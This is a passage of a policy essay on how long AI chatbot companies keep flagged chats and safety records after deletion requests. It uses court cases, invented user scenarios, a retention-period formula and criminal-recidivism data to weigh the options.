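The provincial government also wanted the chats. When it announced its own lawsuit in September, its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share them (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Once thousands of the messages were part of the California case, OpenAI asked the judge to keep them from the public.

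CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the judge ordered the chats released on 8 December, except for conversations about making weapons and explosives, which the two sides must discuss further. She found that OpenAI hadn't given specific, compelling reasons to override the public's usual access to court records, especially since the press had already published much of the material.

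OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, but the judge called the reference vague and noted that nobody from the province had asserted a privacy interest. OpenAI had also cited the police investigation, although the police hadn't asked for secrecy. Its third argument relied on the Stored Communications Act, an American law that restricts disclosure of electronic communications, but the judge found that OpenAI hadn't shown the Act applied to ChatGPT.

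That last finding could matter to people outside the case. The same Act limits when an email provider can give the government the contents of messages. If other courts decide the Act doesn't cover chatbots, Marta's chats could have less protection than her emails, though constitutional limits on searches might still apply. The judge ruled only on what OpenAI had shown in this dispute, so the question is still open.

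There is a good case for publishing these chats. The lawsuits are partly about how ChatGPT answered the shooter, a troubled young person, and the public can't judge that without reading the answers. OpenAI defended her privacy, but it also had an obvious interest in keeping embarrassing answers out of the news. The shooter can't object to publication, however, and neither can anyone she mentioned who doesn't know they are in the chats.

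The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI affected far more people, none of whom had threatened anyone. In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including chats that users had erased. The duty to preserve new chats ended that September, but for several months OpenAI couldn't delete many ordinary users' chats on its usual schedule.

In November 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to give publishers 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Anderson Kill's *AI Weekly Update for the Week of November 2, 2025* (2025). The publishers, who had first asked for 1.4 billion, wanted to measure how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles or gave readers a substitute for them. The judge rejected OpenAI's privacy concerns and its offer to run the searches itself.

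The order had safeguards. The sample left out deleted and temporary chats, OpenAI removed identifying details, and the publishers had to keep the logs confidential. Anonymised chats can still identify people, but the safeguards show that a court can get evidence without exposing everything a company holds.

The preservation order also shows that a court can make a company keep data past its retention period. If Marta deletes everything she can and the company exempts her flags, only the flags remain, and an opponent's lawyer could request them, perhaps in a custody dispute years later. They would probably be the most damaging part of her history, and the ordinary chats that put them in context would be gone.

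A company can't hand over data it doesn't have, and OpenAI said the preservation order did not affect its customers who have zero data retention. It is uncertain whether a court could obtain logs on a customer's own servers in a lawsuit against the AI company. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has addressed this question.

### Outside auditors

Users can't check whether a company deletes flags on time or whether its reviewers open chats without a reason, so an independent auditor should. The auditor could pick random entries from the access log and ask to see the flag that justified each one. The auditor would also have to read a small sample of chats to measure how often flags are wrong. For a random sample of n flags, the margin of error is at most about 1/√n, so 1,000 flags would give a figure accurate to about three percentage points, whether the company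 held 100,000 flags or ten million.

The objection to auditors is that more strangers would read private conversations. The company can reduce the intrusion by removing names and letting auditors work only on its premises. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a similar arrangement, which OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026. Four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess OpenAI's safeguards, monitoring systems and model alignment in a secure environment on site. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

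The programme shows that a company can give outsiders access, but testing whether a monitor catches a dangerous model is different from checking whether OpenAI deleted Marta's flag. The DeepLearning.AI article found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published an independent audit of its new system for businesses.

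## What a limited exemption could look like

A company can choose which safety records to exempt from deletion. It could keep a single code that stops a banned user from coming back, or keep every flagged chat for years. The table lists six possibilities, from narrowest to broadest.

| What survives deletion | What it can prevent | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only dangers visible in the current chat | Nothing |
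| A hashed identifier | A banned user's return with the same phone or email address | The fact that the company banned whoever uses that phone or address |
| An enforcement record without the chat | A repeat offender passing as a first offender | An accusation, with its reason and date |
| A short safety note that expires | An assistant missing a danger spread over several chats | A summary of a crisis or a suspicion, for a few weeks |
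| The full text, while an investigation is open | The loss of evidence before anyone has decided what to do | Everything in the chat, including details about other people |
| Everything flagged, for years | Slow patterns, and old decisions that a reviewer could correct | The jokes, fiction and worst nights of many harmless people |

Keeping no history could burden users who have done nothing wrong, even though it seems kindest to users. Blumstein and Nakamura (2009), in *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, mention a similar worry that some employers who can't see criminal records may guess from an applicant's race instead, which hurts applicants who have no record. An AI company that can't recognise the people it has banned might likewise ask everyone for identity documents or make its filters stricter for all users.

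A hashed identifier reveals little, but it isn't anonymous. There are few enough phone numbers that a thief could hash them all and see which hashes match a stolen list. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, unless the thief also gets the key.

### Four invented users

The same rule can affect people very differently:

- **Ines** writes crime novels with an assistant's help, and its filter often flags her drafts. She deletes them when a book is finished.
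- **Paul** told an assistant two years ago that he wanted to die. He deleted the conversation the next morning and has been well for a long time.
- **Viktor** lost his account after a reviewer confirmed that he had threatened his former wife in several chats. He asks the company to erase his data and then opens a new account.
- **Ruth** lent her laptop to her brother, who typed a threat against a colleague into her account. A filter flagged it.

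| What survives deletion | Ines | Paul | Viktor | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Her flags disappear | Nothing remains | He can return with the same phone | The flag disappears |
| Hashed identifier | No effect unless she is banned | Nothing remains | Blocked if he reuses his phone or email address | If banned, she can't return with her own phone |
| Enforcement record | No effect unless a reviewer mistakes a draft for a threat | Nothing remains, since he broke no rule | A reviewer who catches him can see why he was banned | If banned, she has her brother's threat on her record |
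| Short safety note | Possibly a few weeks of guarded answers | The note expired long ago | Adds little to the ban | Possibly a few weeks of guarded answers |
| Text during an investigation | A reviewer reads the draft and closes the case | Nothing remains once any case has closed | His threats stay available until the case ends | She can show that the words aren't hers |
| Everything flagged, for years | Flagged drafts pile up | His worst night is still on file | The evidence outlasts the need for it | Her brother's words stay on her file |

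Keeping everything harms Ines and Paul and prevents nothing, because neither of them is dangerous. If the filter flags one of Ines' chapters a week, a two-year limit leaves about 100 chapters on file. A note could have helped Paul in the first few weeks after his crisis, but in the EU the company would need his consent or a specific law to keep it after he asked them to erase it. Two years later, his old chat mostly creates a risk that someone will read it.

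A hashed identifier won't stop Viktor if he borrows a phone, but an archive of his old chats probably wouldn't catch him either. When the company does recognise him, a reviewer can see from the enforcement record that he was banned for threats and not for spam, and can check whether he has started again.

Ruth's case is the hardest because the records that contain the least about her are also the hardest for her to challenge. She can't dispute the ban with only a hash and a line reading "banned for threats". The original message might help her, because it might name her brother's workplace or show that he wrote it while she was on a train. A company could keep the message until the time for an appeal has passed, then keep only an identifier, a reason and a date. It should also let her download a copy before deleting the message, in case she needs it later.

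### Calculating an expiry date

A company should keep a record only while the harm it can expect to prevent outweighs the burden on the person. Older records usually prevent less harm, but the burden continues for as long as the company keeps them.

In an example with invented numbers, a new record prevents 8 units of harm a month, and this benefit halves every six months. The record also does the person 1 unit of harm a month through worse answers, worry and the risk of a leak. The benefit falls to 4 units after six months, 2 after a year and 1 after 18 months. It then only equals the harm the record does, so the company should delete the record.

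If B is the starting benefit, C the constant cost and h the time the benefit takes to halve, the break-even time is:

t = h × log₂(B / C)

In the example, log₂(8 / 1) is 3, and three periods of six months make 18 months. The social app in the Finnish case coincidentally also kept its file on banned users for 18 months.

Deleting the record a few months before or after the right date does little harm. Keeping it for 18 months prevents about 61 units of harm and causes 18, a net benefit of about 43. If the company keeps it for two years, the net benefit is still about 41. Over seven years, however, the record prevents about 69 units of harm and causes 84, a net harm of about 15.

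The formula also shows which facts matter most:

- **Seriousness:** Doubling the starting benefit adds only one halving period, or six months.
- **Speed of fading:** If the benefit takes a year to halve, the break-even time doubles to three years.
- **Accuracy:** If 8 units is the benefit of a correct flag and only one flag in ten is correct, the average benefit is 0.8 units. That is below the cost from the first day, so the company shouldn't keep such flags at all unless a reviewer checks them.
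- **Cost:** A hashed identifier that costs the person a quarter of a unit could last 30 months, if it prevented as much harm. A ban that locks someone out of a tool they need for work might cost 4 units, and should then end after six months.

The benefit must include only what the record adds. If the filter would catch Viktor's next threat anyway, the company can't count stopping it as a benefit of keeping his old ones. Choosing the "units" also raises the hard moral question of how to weigh a tiny chance of preventing a death against a small harm to thousands of people. The formula doesn't settle that question, but to use it, a company that wants to keep records for seven years has to state what it believes about the risk.

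### How quickly past behaviour stops predicting

No one has published figures on how fast the risk fades after a worrying chat. The closest good evidence comes from criminal records. In *'Redemption' in an Era of Widespread Criminal Background Checks* (National Institute of Justice, 2009), Blumstein and Nakamura write that employers generally pick an arbitrary cut-off, such as five or ten years. Seven is also common, they note, perhaps because five seems too short and ten too long. Anthropic's limit for classification scores is also seven years.

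Blumstein and Nakamura obtained the records of more than 88,000 people whose first adult arrest in New York State was in 1980, and looked for new arrests over the next 27 years. For each year, they calculated the hazard, which is the share of people with no new arrest until then who were arrested that year. The table shows how many years they found it took for the hazard to fall to the arrest rate of all New Yorkers of the same age.

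| First arrest | Aged 16 | Aged 18 | Aged 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 8.5 | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| Burglary | 4.9 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Aggravated assault | 4.9 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

How long people take to match their peers depends on the offence and their age at first arrest. Those first arrested for robbery at 16 took almost twice as long as those first arrested for it at 20.

At the crossing point, people still had a 9–10% chance of a new arrest each year. That matched the average risk for their age, but the average includes people with several arrests. Among people who had never been arrested, the yearly risk was below 3% even at 16.

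Blumstein and Nakamura therefore also calculated a stricter measure, for an employer who accepts a yearly risk of arrest up to five percentage points above that of someone never arrested. People first arrested at 18 met this standard after 4.8 years for a property crime and 8.0 years for a violent one. Even after 20 years, their risk was still slightly higher than that of people never arrested.

The true periods may be longer, because the data missed arrests in other states. Some groups were also small, with only 205 people first arrested for aggravated assault at 18. Many arrests don't lead to a conviction, and Blumstein and Nakamura expected the periods to be longer for people who had been convicted.

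Most of the fall in risk comes early. In two studies they cite, about two-thirds of the released American prisoners who were rearrested within three years were rearrested in the first. If the number rearrested fell by the same proportion each year, it halved about every eight months. That is close to the six months in the invented example, but a small extra risk remained after 20 years, so a simple halving rule can understate the later danger.

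Chats may show a different pattern from arrests because an arrest usually follows something the police believe a person did, whereas a chat may record only a thought. Anger can pass in a day, but the Tumbler Ridge attack came about eight months after OpenAI banned the attacker's account. One retention period for all "violent content" would be too long for most flagged users and might be too short for a few.

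The comparison with peers also works less well when the harm is very rare. Suppose one user in 100,000 is planning serious violence, and people with an old flag are 100 times as likely to be doing so. The flag is still a strong predictor by the statistical test, but 999 out of 1,000 people who have one are not planning any violence.

An AI company also can't easily tell who has stayed out of trouble. Police records include a new arrest no matter which department makes it, but a user who stops triggering flags may have calmed down, moved to another chatbot or learned to word things differently. Still, a company could calculate a useful version of the New York curve. It could measure what share of users with a confirmed violation commit another each month, and compare that with the rate among other users who use the chatbot about as much. The time it takes for the two rates to meet would be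 a much better basis for a retention period than a round number.

### Telling users and checking flags

Regulators and campaigners have proposed many of the safeguards a limited exemption would need, though usually for AI or online platforms in general. *Profiling tools for online safety* (2025), from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives guidance to services that profile users to keep people safe. The ICO is reviewing it because of the Data (Use and Access) Act.

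The ICO's *How do we use profiling tools fairly and transparently?* warns that a service is unlikely to be treating users fairly if it doesn't tell them how it uses their data. PPC Land's *ICO publishes guidance on profiling tools for online safety compliance* lists the places where users should find this information, including sign-up information, dashboards and notices of moderation decisions. Services should also provide it next to the delete button.

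A plain notice with an end date is enough for Viktor, but telling Paul during a crisis that the company is keeping a record could frighten him. It would be better to ask whether he wants the assistant to keep a note for 30 days so it can be more careful, and to respect his decision if he says no.

Human confirmation would protect Ines more than anyone, provided the reviewer thinks the decision through. In its 2025 consultation draft, the EDPB warned that a decision to remove online content still counts as fully automated if the person making it "draws strongly" on the software's recommendation.

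Reviewers also need the power to disagree. The Council of Europe, a 46-country organisation separate from the EU, is drafting privacy guidelines for systems built on language models. Rijo (2026), in *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents*, reports that the August draft calls for human review before an AI agent does something with significant or irreversible effects, and for the reviewer to have real authority to pause, override or reverse it. The same standard would suit a reviewer deciding whether to ban Ruth.

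One simple check on reviewers is the share of flags they confirm. In the earlier violence example, fewer than 1% of the flags were right. If reviewers confirmed nearly all the flags from a detector like that, they would be approving them without properly checking them.

A company could also delete any flag that no reviewer confirms within, say, 30 days. This would stop unchecked suspicions from piling up and give the company a reason to hire enough reviewers. But a flag about a real threat could be deleted while it waits for review, so reviewers would have to read the most serious flags first.

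For appeals, *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, from the research institute Data & Society, recommends that American states require a clear way to complain, deadlines for the company's response and human review. A successful appeal should remove the flag and anything the company based on it.

### Limits on time and use

Expiry dates protect people who don't know a record exists or don't have the energy to appeal it. In *How long should we keep personal information for*, the ICO tells services not to hold profiling data indefinitely "just in case" it becomes useful. Services must set a retention period and review it regularly, but the regulator lets each one choose the length. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study of how chatbot companies use people's chats, also lists indefinite retention as a risk.

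The *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a 2026 US model law by Winters, Williams and Bouffard, would let companies keep chat logs for at most five years, unless the law required longer. Users could see any chat logs and personal data the company had kept. "Personal data" includes inferences, so Ruth should be able to find her flag. The model law comes from the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. According to EPIC (2026), two members of Congress introduced a federal bill based on it in July 2026.

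Five years is a weak limit for flagged chats, since Anthropic normally deletes them after two years. The limit also covers only records of what the user and the chatbot wrote. It probably doesn't cover a classification score, so a company could delete Paul's chat on time and keep a high self-harm score for much longer. Any time limit should cover scores and notes as well as the text.

Periodic review can shorten how long a record is kept, but it can also become routine renewal, as may happen with hospital flags. A safer rule is for the record to expire unless a reviewer gives a new reason to keep it. If Viktor tries to open another account in the tenth month, that could justify a new period, but his earlier threats alone shouldn't be enough.

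The ban on other uses needs to be specific. Under the model law, companies couldn't sell chat logs or use them to choose adverts, and the government would need a wiretap warrant to obtain them. Winters and colleagues also restrict emotional profiling, or inferring a user's emotions or vulnerabilities, but they exempt processing "for purposes of user safety". The exemption is reasonable because an assistant can't respond to a crisis without noticing it. But the bill doesn't define user safety, and a company could stretch the term to cover a permanent profile of Paul's moods. Limiting the exemption to named harms and short periods would mostly prevent this.

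European law may also limit records that a company keeps mainly for the police. The EDPB cites a 2023 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a company like Meta can't, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in sharing data with the police to prevent crime, because that is unrelated to its business. The company can share data when a law requires it to, and the EDPB accepts that legitimate interest may sometimes be enough. A company can therefore keep a record of Viktor's ban to protect its own service, but it would struggle to justify keeping everyone's flagged chats in case the police later want them.

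The May 2026 version of the Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* says that a risk assessment doesn't make processing legitimate by itself, and may show that the company shouldn't start processing at all. The guidelines interpret an existing treaty and create no new duties. The drafting committee planned to adopt them in November 2026.

### Publishing the numbers

Data & Society proposes that companies report how often their systems detect a crisis, how many detections are wrong and how many real crises they miss. Under the model law, companies would have to publish information from their risk assessments at least every quarter. Companies that use an exemption should also publish how many records they kept after a user tried to delete them, how many of those a reviewer confirmed, how many appeals succeeded and how many records expired on time.

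Missed cases are the hardest to count. If one unflagged chat in 100,000 contained a real threat, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 private chats to find one. A company could instead check whether its filters had flagged chats linked to known incidents, but this would leave out every case that never became public.

A company could much more easily publish how old each record was when it changed a decision. Suppose it reported that 900 of 1,000 such decisions relied on records less than three months old, and only two on records older than a year. Outsiders could see that it gained very little from keeping records for more than a year, and the company would have to explain why it still did.
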